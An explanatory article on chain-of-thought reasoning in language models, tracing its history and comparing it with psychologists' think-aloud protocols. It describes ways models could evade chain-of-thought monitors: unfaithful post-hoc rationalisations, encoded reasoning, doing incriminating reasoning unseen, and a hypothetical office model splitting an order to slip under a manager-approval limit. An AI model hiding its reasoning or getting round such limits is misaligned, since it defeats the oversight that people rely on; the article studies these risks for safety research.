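# Chain-of-thought as a window into AI decisions, and the comparison with thinking aloud

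## What is a chain of thought, and how does a language model produce one?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. Language models are neural networks that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. A chain of thought often looks like working on scrap paper, with the problem restated, intermediate results, and occasionally a mistake and its correction. Earlier models answered at once, and the only trace of how they had arrived at an answer was numbers inside the network that no one could read. Written steps seemed to offer a way around that problem. Safety researchers now read them, or use other software to read them, for signs of what a model is about to do. This practice can be compared to an old method in psychology in which people talk aloud while they solve a problem. How much a reader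 can learn from the text depends first on how the model produces it.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list. A common word may be a single token, while a rare word may be split into several. Each token is converted into a list of numbers, which the network passes through a stack of layers. Each layer is a set of arithmetic operations whose settings, called weights, come from training. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each layer brings in information from earlier tokens and then transforms the result. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It produces a probability for every token on the list, and the software then picks one token.

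The model then adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. An answer of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred runs of the network, and the model's own words make up a growing share of its input.

Later passes can also use the activations that the network computed for earlier tokens, but each layer can draw only on those from the layers below it. When the tenth layer works on a new token, it can use what the first nine layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what the thirtieth layer computed. A result computed near the top of the stack can therefore get back to the bottom only as a written token. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the text as a form of working memory, which matters most when a problem needs a long series of dependent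 steps. *What's your AI thinking?* (Tekofsky, 2025), a plain-language introduction, likens it to a scratch pad on which the model passes notes to itself.

### The cafeteria problem

The standard example comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the Google paper that named the technique. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. How many does it have now?

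The prompt, the text given to the model, began with a solved example about a man named Roger, who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. One version of the example gave only the answer, 11, while the other explained that two cans of three make six balls and that five plus six is 11. Models tend to continue the pattern they are given. The model answered a new problem with 27 after the short example, but after the long one it wrote out its steps and reached the correct answer, 9.

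To get the direct answer right, the network would have had to determine that "used" calls for subtraction and "bought" for addition, and carry out both operations, all in its activations, before writing the number. Something went wrong there, and the output doesn't show what. A reader can't even guess at the mistake, because no sum or difference of 23, 20 and 6 equals 27.

With written steps the work spreads over many passes. The table groups them.

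| Where the text has got to | Work done unseen, in activations | Passed on as text |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | Finding the starting quantity | 23 apples at the start |
| 23 apples at the start | Working out that lunch reduces the stock | 20 used, so 23 − 20 = |
| 23 − 20 = | The subtraction | 3 |
| 3 apples left | Working out that a purchase adds to the stock | 6 bought, so 3 + 6 = |
| 3 + 6 = | The addition | 9 |
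| The answer is | Finding the last result | 9 |

Once the 3 is on the page, later passes can read it instead of working it out again, and each remaining step is easy. But the text shows only the result of the subtraction, while the method the network used to subtract stays in the activations. The middle column also lists only work that the network must have finished by that point, and it may have finished earlier. In principle, it could have had the 9 in its activations before it wrote any of the solution, and the text would look the same. Wei and colleagues expressed a similar reservation, writing that fully characterising the computations behind an answer was still an open question.

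The position of the reasoning matters. In one experiment, a model that gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards did about as well as it did with no reasoning at all. This is consistent with how the model generates text, since a token can influence only the tokens that come after it.

The gains from chain of thought were large on hard problems and small or absent on easy ones. On GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models tested. *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (Wei and Zhou, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM scored 58%, with a calculator doing the arithmetic, against 55% for the best earlier system, a model trained specially for the task. Models with fewer than about 100 billion weights wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and did not benefit.

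Wei and colleagues also read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer. The logic and mathematics were correct in 48 of them, and the other two had reached the answer by coincidence. This checked whether the steps were valid, but it does not establish that the model relied on them.

### Prompted text, trained reasoning and displayed summaries

The name "chain of thought" has since spread to texts with quite different origins, and a finding about one need not hold for another.

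In 2022, "chain of thought" meant text elicited by changing the wording of a prompt, not the model's weights. The prompt did not always need a worked example. Tekofsky reproduces a case in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked how many of a juggler's 16 balls were blue golf balls, given that half were golf balls and half of those were blue. It answered 8. With the phrase "Let's think step by step" added, it wrote out both halvings and answered 4. This reasoning is ordinary output, and Korbak and colleagues point out that it is subject to the same pressures to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model writes.

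Reasoning models arrived in 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, described training the model to use its chain of thought well, by breaking hard steps into simpler ones, correcting mistakes and dropping approaches that fail. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with both more training and more computation spent on reasoning before the answer. Long written reasoning is now standard, and developers cannot switch it off in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

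The training method is reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, the program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that text resembling the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one version of this method. The score for a first model, R1-Zero, was the sum of two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. The accuracy part checked the final answer, which in mathematics the model had to put in a set place, such as a box. The format part checked that the reasoning sat between the right pair of markers. The score did not depend on whether the steps were sound or whether they described what the network had computed. As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer responses and solved more problems. Korbak and colleagues compare reasoning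 text trained this way to activations, because training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. In practice, training also shapes the reasoning text more directly. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek's finished R1 model first learned from examples of written reasoning, and that its later training included a reward for keeping to one language.

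Users often see neither of these texts. OpenAI withheld o1's raw reasoning from the start and showed a model-generated summary instead. Its stated reasons included user experience and competitive advantage. It also wanted to be able to monitor the raw text for signs of manipulation. That meant not training the model to make this text please users or comply with policy, and OpenAI did not want to show users such unfiltered text.

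The large American companies still withhold their models' raw reasoning. OpenAI does not expose it from its hosted models, though developers can request a summary. In an example from its current guide, a model is asked for the capital of France. The summary runs to several sentences and includes an idea about adding a hint of Parisian charm, while the answer is one plain sentence. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and the newest Claude models omit even that unless a developer asks for it. Customers pay for the full reasoning either way. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which the system returns only a summary of the reasoning.

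DeepSeek does return the reasoning itself, according to its *Thinking Mode* guide. Raw reasoning is also available from models whose weights anyone can download, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which the company wrote *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

A Claude user who opens the reasoning panel is reading a summary that one model wrote of another model's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) rank evidence by its distance from the computation, starting with the closest: activations, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation given to the user. They warn that a summary can drop hedging and backtracking that a careful reader would want to see, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure how often this happens,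 since their experiments used only activations and raw text. The concern is still reasonable, and it limits what anyone can conclude from a summary alone.

### Legible, plausible, faithful, monitorable

Four properties of reasoning text are easy to run together, and much of the disagreement about chain of thought comes from doing so.

Legibility is how easily a human reader can follow the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade it from 0, for gibberish or text in a language other than the user's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Five reasoning models scored between 97% and just under 100% of the maximum on difficult questions they had answered correctly. The researchers deliberately left the quality of the reasoning out of the grade, so a text can get full marks even if it is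 confused or reveals nothing about the final answer.

Plausibility is how convincing the text sounds, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, well before reasoning models existed. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about how the model works, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, and cannot detect the error by reading carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its prediction would not need the explanation.

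They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any readable account of a network's computation leaves something out, so someone determined to find a mismatch will find one. It is more useful to ask whether an account is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) narrows the question further, from whole responses to each written step's role in the answer.

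*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a simple account of how a chain of thought can be unfaithful. In faithful reasoning, information travels from the prompt to the written steps and then to the answer. When reasoning is unfaithful, information takes a shortcut straight from the prompt to the answer, and the steps are a post-hoc rationalisation, a justification for a choice the model made on other grounds.

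Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. The model rejects an applicant and writes that their income is low and two payments were late. This explanation is legible, and a loan officer would find it plausible. Then the bank's engineers change only the postcode, and the model approves the application. When they restore the postcode and instead raise the income and remove the late payments, the model still rejects it. The explanation is unfaithful because the decision depended on the postcode, which it never mentions.

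Monitorability is how well an observer can detect or predict properties of a model's behaviour from the available evidence, here mainly its chain of thought. Researchers can measure it more directly than faithfulness because they can compare the observer's verdict with what the model did. Li and colleagues' definition requires a monitor to beat a simple baseline on cases it has not seen before. A result therefore applies only to the monitor tested and the property it was looking for.

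An incomplete text can pass that test. Suppose an office lets a model order supplies, but any purchase above 500 dollars needs a manager's approval. The model compares suppliers, settles on ten chairs for 900 dollars, and places two orders of five. The only reasoning it writes down is that two orders will each stay under the limit. This is a poor account of the decision because it leaves out the comparison of suppliers, the choice of chair and whatever else went into the purchase. It is still enough for a monitor that looks for attempts to get round the spending rule, though it is no use to one that checks whether the model favours a certain supplier.

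## Why was written reasoning expected to make models transparent?

Engineers call the unreadable inner workings of a neural network the black box problem. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents reasoning models as a partial solution to this problem, because developers now train them to "think out loud" before they answer. The expectation that written reasoning would make models transparent took shape between 2017 and 2025. Much of the early work came from people who wanted models to get better at mathematics and noticed that they could read the models' steps.

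### Earlier ways of explaining an answer

The saliency map was a common tool that coloured the parts of an input by how strongly they affected the output. If a network labels a photograph as a wolf and the map highlights the snow behind the animal, developers learn that the background influenced the label, which is useful. But the map doesn't show how the network used the highlighted parts. For the cafeteria problem, it might highlight 23, 20 and 6, and a reader would still not know whether the network had added or subtracted them.

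Other researchers trained models to explain their answers in sentences, written either with the answer or after it. Unlike a coloured map, a sentence can describe an operation. But the answer did not depend on the explanation. Developers trained these models to produce explanations that sounded right, and nothing ensured that they matched how the model had chosen its answer.

Steps written before the answer looked better on both counts. They described operations, and they came early enough to affect the result.

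### Algebra problems and scratchpads

For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues collected more than 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written solution that they called a rationale. They likened rationales to the working that examiners require from students as proof of understanding. One problem is to find the probability that two cards drawn from a pack of 52 are both kings. Its rationale is that 6 of the 1,326 possible pairs are pairs of kings, so the probability is 6/1,326, or 1/221.

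Their system wrote a rationale by generating and running a small program. Some instructions added a word to the solution, while others did a calculation and kept the result in memory. To write 1,326, a program could take the 52 from the question and the 2 it had just written, apply a built-in operation that counts combinations, store the result and copy it into the text. Because the system picked an answer only after completing the rationale, Ling and colleagues called the rationale "a more faithful representation of the steps used in computing the answer" than the usual explanations. Standard models of the time did no better than chance on these problems, and the new system doubled the baseline's accuracy.

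Their claim of faithfulness was better supported than the same claim about a modern language model would be, because anyone could look up in the program which operation had produced the 1,326. When a language model writes that number, the calculation behind it is in the activations, where it can't be looked up in the same way.

A 2026 history of the idea from the Stanford AI Lab describes another early system, which Camburu and colleagues built in 2018. It wrote an explanation before choosing a label, and its designers hoped this would give people more confidence that a correct label had the right reasons behind it. According to the history, this matters for safety because a model that is right for the right reasons should behave more predictably in untested situations, so an overseer who can read the reasons has fewer cases to check.

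Large language models first wrote out their reasoning in scratchpads. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) noted that a model answering in one forward pass spends the same computation on a hard problem as on an easy one, so they trained models to write out intermediate results before answering. For 29 + 57, a model learned to add 9 and 7, write 6 and carry 1, then add 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, and answer 86. After training on sums of up to eight digits, large enough models could solve some sums with nine or ten digits, while models trained without a scratchpad solved none of them. On polynomials, accuracy was 32% after training without a scratchpad and 51% after training with one.

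Nye and colleagues listed transparency last among four advantages of the scratchpad. Researchers could read it, spot common errors and revise the format, which Nye and colleagues had found useful in their own work. But the scratchpad was readable because they had chosen the algorithm and trained the model to write out its steps in a set notation. When a model predicted line by line what a Python program would do, they could check its prediction against a record of the real run. There is no such record for checking a chain of thought about whether to approve a loan.

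### The interpretable window

Wei and colleagues dropped the set notation and the special training. They introduced their method by asking readers to consider their own thought process when solving a word problem, and said they wanted language models to generate something similar. They listed several advantages, including that a chain of thought provides "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", which suggests how the model might have reached an answer and where it went wrong. They added in the same sentence that nobody could yet fully describe the computations behind an answer. In an appendix, they describe interpretability as "just a side effect" of a method for solving problems that take several steps.

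One of the paper's checks bears on how much written reasoning reveals about a model's answers. A hand check of 50 correct answers from LaMDA found sound steps in 48, though the appendix counts 49. The exception the paper prints is a problem about 36 penguins. A third go swimming, another third go inside, and the question is how many remain. LaMDA worked out that 12 had gone swimming and 12 had gone inside, then answered 12 without subtracting, which is correct because the remaining third is also 12.

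Such accidents are rare when the answer could be any number. Wei and colleagues warn that they are much more likely with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, where a model can easily reach the right option through bad reasoning. Many decisions an overseer would care about, such as whether to approve a payment, have only two or three options, so the figure of 48 out of 50 does not apply to them.

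The other is an experiment that put the answer before the steps. The steps helped only when they came first, which suggests that they did more than bring relevant knowledge to the surface. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the GSM8K word problems with no steps, 14.3% with the steps first and 6.1% with the steps last. When asked to join the last letters of the words in a name, it scored 77.5% with the steps first and zero with the steps last. The researchers also replaced the steps with a row of dots as long as the equation the problem called for. This gave the model extra forward passes but no written content, and it scored 6.4% on GSM8K, no better than with a direct answer.

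This is good evidence that the words themselves helped, and that they had to come before the answer. But the result is an average over many problems, and it does not show that any particular answer depended on the steps before it. LaMDA solved nearly half as many problems without steps as with them, so some of the problems it solved with steps may be ones it could have solved without them.

### Reading the steps for safety

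In 2022, people who worried about the risks of advanced AI began to value readable steps for their own sake. The research organisation Ought made the case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. It contrasted outcome-based systems, which developers adjust as a whole to produce good final results, with process-based systems, in which developers divide the task into steps that people understand and supervise those steps. Ought pointed out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan well, even though nobody had launched many similar telescopes to see how they performed.

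Ought gave two reasons for preferring process to results. For some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over several decades, results arrive too late to train on. A system trained on results may also learn to game the measurements, and a capable enough one eventually will if corrupting the figures is easier than improving what they measure. Ought hoped that a system made of parts with known roles would avoid this problem and offer "safety by construction".

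But Ought also warned that developers can almost always raise a score by training the whole system on it from end to end, which tends to destroy the meaning of the separate parts. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way had already displaced more structured ones. OpenAI later tried process supervision in mathematics and found that a scoring model trained on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. OpenAI hoped the method would prove both more capable and better aligned with what people want, but noted that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

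Tamera Lanham applied a similar idea to chain of thought in *Externalized reasoning oversight*, an August 2022 post. Lanham proposed making a language model think out loud and using the text to oversee it. Automated tools would scan the reasoning for signs of deception or power-seeking and could stop an action before it took effect.

The plan required tests of whether the written reasoning was authentic, ways to build models that would pass those tests, and tools for reading the reasoning and acting on it. Authentic meant above all that the reasoning was responsible for the answer. Lanham thought the tests available at the time were far from foolproof. One suggestion for building models that would pass was to give them fewer layers, so that they could do less in their activations and would have to rely more on the text. Lanham also warned that training a model on whether people approved of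 its reasoning could teach it to hide things there.

### From o1 to the position paper

According to the Stanford AI Lab, the first working demonstration came in November 2023, when Naihin and colleagues built a monitor for AutoGPT, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own. The monitor caught more unsafe behaviour when it could read the agent's written thoughts as well as its actions. Little followed for more than a year. One explanation in the Stanford history is that researchers did not yet think a model would need a chain of thought to do anything dangerous. An analysis from September 2024 found that written reasoning mostly did not help outside mathematics, logic and coding.

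By then OpenAI had announced o1. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls in *An Alien Mind* that its developers saw the potential for monitoring while they were developing reasoning models. He argues that much of a reasoning model's ability comes from the written process. If training rewards only the result and leaves the process alone, the text has "no direct incentive in training to hide any misaligned ideas or objectives". Pachocki acknowledges that a model may also have bad tendencies that do not need a chain of thought, and his argument gives no reason to expect it to write those down. A monitor can watch only the extra ability that comes from reasoning.

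Ought wanted people to supervise the reasoning steps so that they could trust the result, while OpenAI left the steps unsupervised so that people could believe what they read there. Both plans depend on readable reasoning, but a developer cannot fully apply both to the same text.

In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a position paper, endorsed by the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. In it, Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might be monitorable. The first is necessity, meaning that a model cannot do some tasks without writing its reasoning down. The second is propensity, a tendency to write reasoning down even when the task does not require it. They claim that on hard enough tasks today's models must use the text as working memory, and that "by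 default, humans can understand this chain of thought".

They do not claim that all the relevant reasoning appears in the chain of thought. Even on a hard task, a model could write harmless-looking steps and do the incriminating reasoning in its activations. They also don't know whether the most serious harms require hard reasoning at all. They think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage, likely do. They think this is less likely once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks, because a single careless action could then cause serious harm.

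The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might return to an earlier version. The paper takes no position on whether users should see the raw text. Showing it would let users report problems, but it could also pressure developers to train models to write text that looks safe.

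In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the paper, Korbak (2025) said that AI agents reason in English in large part because of luck. Ten years earlier, researchers had expected agents to reason in long lists of numbers, with no goals or plans that a person could read. Many researchers who work on monitoring now share Korbak's view, since the people who developed chain of thought wanted better performance. Companies have kept it for the same reason, and they would have a commercial motive to switch if a less readable method performed better.

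### Six arguments

These authors gave different reasons for expecting the text to be informative, and often combined several. The table separates them.

| Basis | Premises | Conclusion | Does it need the comparison with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human language | The steps are in ordinary words. The model uses those words with their ordinary meanings. | A person can understand the steps without decoding them. | Only a shared language, not a shared way of thinking |
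| Order | A writer can tailor an explanation to an answer that is already on the page. The steps come before the answer. | The model did not tailor the steps to an answer already on the page. | No |
| Dependence | Accuracy falls when the steps are missing or come after the answer. The best explanation is that the model uses them. | The steps are part of what produces the answer. | No |
| Necessity | Hard tasks take more consecutive steps than one forward pass allows. Only written tokens can carry results from the upper layers back to the lower ones. | On hard tasks, some of the essential reasoning must pass through the text. | No |
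| Human form | When people write or speak their reasoning, it shows something of how they reached an answer. Models learned from such reasoning and write in the same form. | A model's reasoning shows something of how the model reached its answer. | Yes |
| Outcome-only training | Training shapes the steps only through their effect on a rewarded answer. Disguising a plan in the steps does not improve the answer. | Training does not directly push the model to disguise its plans. | No |

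The argument from human language mainly shows that people can read a model's reasoning. That reasoning could still be deceptive, just as a fraudulent letter can be written in clear English. Understanding the reasoning also depends on the words keeping their usual meanings, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle use tokens in a way nobody can decode. They think current models do not, because training on vast amounts of human text gives them a strong tendency to use language as people do.

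Writing the reasoning before the answer rules out only an explanation composed after the answer was written. The model may have reached the answer earlier, in its activations, as it could have done with the 9 in the cafeteria problem.

Dependence is more informative, and experiments can test it, but a model can depend on the presence of text without depending on what the text says. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists three ways a chain of thought can fail as a basis for monitoring. In the first, the model writes meaningless filler while it computes the answer internally. The dots did not help LaMDA in 2022, but that result does not show whether filler helps later models. The second is post-hoc rationalisation, in which the reasoning appears before the answer even though the model had already chosen it. The third is encoded reasoning, in which text that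 seems readable conceals information, so the words do not mean what a reader takes them to mean.

The necessity argument is the strongest of the six because it rests on how the network is built and does not require the model to be candid. It is also the narrowest, since it covers only tasks too hard for the network to complete in its activations, and only some of the reasoning on those. It assumes a standard transformer, but Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that lets a network run some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Part of the model's reasoning is therefore not in natural language, and the more reasoning a model can do without writing it out, the fewer tasks the argument covers.

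Only the argument that the text resembles human reasoning depends on a comparison with people. It assumes that people's reports of their own thinking are informative, which psychologists have long disputed, and that the resemblance extends from the text to the process that produced it. Wei and colleagues declined to assume the latter, writing that imitating human thought processes did not settle whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". Examiners have reason to accept a student's working because they know roughly how students produce it, and they also know that students sometimes copy. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes reasoning text as looking "convincingly like a paper trail", but a model trained on many worked solutions would produce such text whether or not it had followed those steps. Still, the comparison makes the text much more persuasive, and readers can easily rely on it without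 noticing, for instance when they read "wait, that's wrong" as a sign that the model has just noticed an error.

Training a model only on outcomes removes one incentive to disguise its reasoning, but doesn't give it an incentive to disclose that reasoning. The model can leave a plan out of the text without penalty if it doesn't need to write the plan down. The argument also holds only while developers avoid training on the reasoning itself, and Pachocki reports that this has become harder. Modern models mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. He writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", partly for this reason.

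### Objections from 2022

Several of these weaknesses came up in the first replies to Lanham's post. One reader pointed out that many decisions are easier to make than to justify. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before being able to say what has changed. If a model must justify everything in words, it will lose such abilities or make up reasons for them, and it may fall behind a competitor without this requirement. Another reader agreed that this was the main worry and expected larger systems trained end to end to win in the long run. The hopeful answer was that mathematics and programming suit written reasoning well, and that success there might be enough to transform the economy.

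The same reader doubted that a model trained on correct answers would keep reasoning in ordinary English. Such a model would do better if it packed more meaning into each word than people do and used concepts that people have no words for. Developers could penalise departures from ordinary English, but the penalty might preserve only the appearance of human reasoning. This objection weakens the case for outcome-only training, which removes the pressure to keep reasoning readable along with the pressure to disguise it. Korbak and colleagues later listed drift away from readable language among the main threats to monitorability.

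Another reader objected that people invent respectable reasons for decisions they have already made on other grounds, even when they reason privately in words, and asked why a language model would be any different. Lanham replied that good tests should detect reasoning that was not responsible for the conclusion. A further objection was that such tests might be as hard to build as a full account of the network's internals, in which case reading the text would save little work.

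The most fundamental objection was that even an entirely honest chain of thought might not reveal that a plan was harmful. People who drive a species to extinction are seldom trying to. They drain a marsh or clear a forest, and the animals die as a side effect. An AI system carrying out a large project might likewise do great harm without considering the people in its way, and a monitor looking for hostile intentions would find none. Someone would have to work out the plan's consequences independently. Lanham accepted that the proposal did not cover this case, and said it was aimed at reasoning that overseers would reject if they saw it.

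## When does thinking aloud reveal how a person thinks?

In think-aloud studies, psychologists ask people to say whatever comes to mind during a task, and they call the transcript a think-aloud protocol. The practical guide *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994) introduces the method with the example of architects. When asked how they design a building, architects have to answer from memory and may describe the tidy procedure they learned as students. Their drawings show their decisions but not how they reached them.

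In a study by Ronald Hamel, one architect thought aloud while designing a playground. The architect considered a water tap, wondered whether children would prefer something they could play with, thought of a tub, and worried that it would make a mess in winter. The architect briefly went back to the tap, then settled on a tub with water that could be turned off in winter. The finished plan would have shown the tub but not the steps that led to it.

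### Why psychologists distrusted introspection

Around 1900, several laboratories studied the mind by introspection, in which trained observers described their own mental states. When observers in different laboratories disagreed, nobody could check who was right. The behaviourists rejected the method because they wanted psychology to study only what an outsider could observe, and their view prevailed for decades. In 1923 the psychologist Karl Lashley allowed introspection a role in "the preliminary survey", as long as objective measurement followed.

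In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) objected that psychologists had come to dismiss very different kinds of speech as introspection while accepting other speech without question. For example, an experimenter who ignored a person's account of how they solved a problem would still record their spoken answer.

They proposed treating speech as data to be explained, like reaction times or eye movements, rather than as testimony to be believed. Suppose a researcher asks someone who has just solved a puzzle whether they worked towards an intermediate goal. A "yes" is weak evidence, because a person can say it without remembering anything. Naming the goal is better evidence. The best evidence is the person mentioning the goal unprompted while working, since it is hard to see how they could do so at the right moment without having it in mind.

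### Turning speech into steps

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made this kind of evidence central to their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972). They described problem solving as a search in which a person starts with some knowledge, performs operations that add to it, and backs up when a line of thought fails.

One of their tasks was cryptarithmetic, in which letters stand for digits and the solver has to work out which digit each letter represents. The best-known example is DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where the only clue given is that D is 5. The table paraphrases the opening of a session with a subject known as S3 and shows how a researcher might code it.

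| What S3 said, in substance | Operation | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|
| Each D is 5, so T is zero | Process the right-hand column | T is 0 |
| There is no other T, but there is another D | Look for known letters elsewhere | The left-hand column contains a 5 |
| Two Ls equal an R | Process the second column from the right | R comes from doubling L |
| I am carrying a 1, so R is odd | Process the same column again | R is odd |
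| R can be 1, 3, 7 or 9, but not 5 | List the possible values | Four candidates for R |

*Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) describes an early attempt to have a computer do this coding. The paper's notation for "D is 5" is (EQ D 5). Each state of knowledge becomes a box in a diagram called a problem behaviour graph, and each operation becomes a line leading to the next box. When S3 returns to the second column after remembering the carried 1, the graph shows a step back.

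The researchers then write a model of the subject as an ordered list of if-then rules. Under one rule, when the model has just learned something such as (EQ R 7), it chooses a column and processes it. The researchers run the rules on the same puzzle and compare the steps with the graph. A mismatch shows what is missing from the model. For example, Waterman and Newell's short illustrative set of rules did not reproduce S3's return to the second column, because it had no rule for noticing that a column needed a second look.

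This is a demanding test, because a model can reach the right answer and still fail if its steps are in the wrong order. The test is easier when researchers wrote the model's rules using the same transcript, so a model deserves more credit for matching a session that wasn't used to build it. The coding also assumes some theory. Waterman and Newell acknowledged that their categories came from a particular theory of problem solving, and coders who expect problem solving to be a search will tend to interpret the transcript that way.

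### What people can put into words

Ericsson and Simon's theory explains why a transcript of someone thinking aloud might be trustworthy. It assumes a conventional model of memory, in which short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time. Long-term memory holds far more, but a person must bring an item into short-term memory before reporting it. According to the theory, people who think aloud voice some of what is in their short-term memory at that moment.

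Most adults know the sum of 3 and 4 by heart, so they have almost nothing to report when adding them. Multiplying 17 by 45 takes longer, and a person may attend to the 7, the carried 3, and 315 (7 times 45), any of which they could say aloud. A protocol can therefore show the order of the intermediate results, but not how the person produced each one.

Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalisation according to what has to happen between having a thought and voicing it.

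| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices a thought that is already in words | Saying the digits during mental arithmetic | None |
| 2 | Puts a thought of another kind into words | Naming the shapes in a visual puzzle | Slower, but otherwise largely the same |
| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for each move | The thinking itself may change |

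Thinking aloud in their sense covers the first two levels. The third includes some requests that sound harmless. For example, drivers who are asked to mention every hazard they see have to keep checking what they notice against the request, which they would not otherwise do.

The instructions are meant to keep people at the first two levels. Participants should concentrate on the task and say their thoughts as they come, without describing or explaining them to anyone. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), Ericsson and Simon recommend starting with practice problems, because people, especially students, have a strong habit of explaining themselves to a listener. On one practice problem, 24 times 36, a typical participant says "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty".

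These fragments make sense to anyone who works through the multiplication. Six times 4 is 24, with 2 to carry. Six times 2 is 12, and the carried 2 makes 14, which gives 144. Thirty times 24 is 720, and the total is 864. The participant never mentions most of this. Ericsson and Simon regard such disjointed speech as normal for thinking aloud, whereas people explaining themselves tend to speak in full sentences and correct their mistakes.

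### Why asking for reasons changes the task

People often make a move without a reason in mind. Asking them for a reason makes them think of something they would otherwise have skipped.

Several of the experiments that Ericsson and Simon reviewed used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In 1962 Gagné and Smith asked some players to state a reason for every move. Those players needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey later found that players who gave their reasons silently improved as much as those who spoke, so the benefit came from looking for reasons rather than from saying them aloud.

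Asking people to explain their thinking is useful for teaching. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1994 study in which students who were prompted to explain material to themselves remembered and understood it better. But explaining also changes how people solve a puzzle, so a researcher who asks for explanations doesn't record how they normally solve it.

Explaining can also disturb a practised skill. In one study, clinical psychologists judged two series of profiles, and some of them explained their judgements the second time. Those who explained took two or three times as long, and their judgements were less consistent with their earlier ones. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the psychologists normally recognised a pattern, and that being asked to explain made them reason their way to a judgement instead.

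### What a protocol leaves out

The theory implies that protocols will have large gaps even when people report honestly. People recognise a face without attending to the features that identify it, and only the result reaches short-term memory. Much the same happens when they retrieve familiar facts or carry out practised movements. Ericsson and Simon cite an early study of mechanical puzzles in which people could solve the same puzzle several times and still give only a sketchy account of how they did it.

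Practice makes the gaps in people's reports larger. A learner driver attends to the clutch, the mirror and the gear lever separately, but after a year the same driver changes gear with no steps to report. In an experiment from 1935, people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same simple way. They came to favour solutions that fitted the pattern, but didn't report noticing it. When the scrambling was more complicated, they noticed the pattern. Ericsson and Simon suggest that people solved the easy anagrams too automatically to have anything to report.

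Experts can still be useful subjects for the method. Ericsson and Simon wrote in 1998 that experts' protocols contain a good deal of planning, evaluation and reasoning. This may be because experts automate the routine parts of a task and think deliberately about the rest. A chess master may recognise a promising move at once and then spend several minutes working out what would follow. The protocol will contain more about that analysis than about why the move came to mind.

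People also leave out things they did attend to. They tend to stop talking when a problem becomes difficult, which is often when a researcher most wants to hear from them. Some thoughts pass too quickly to say aloud, especially when they lead straight to an action.

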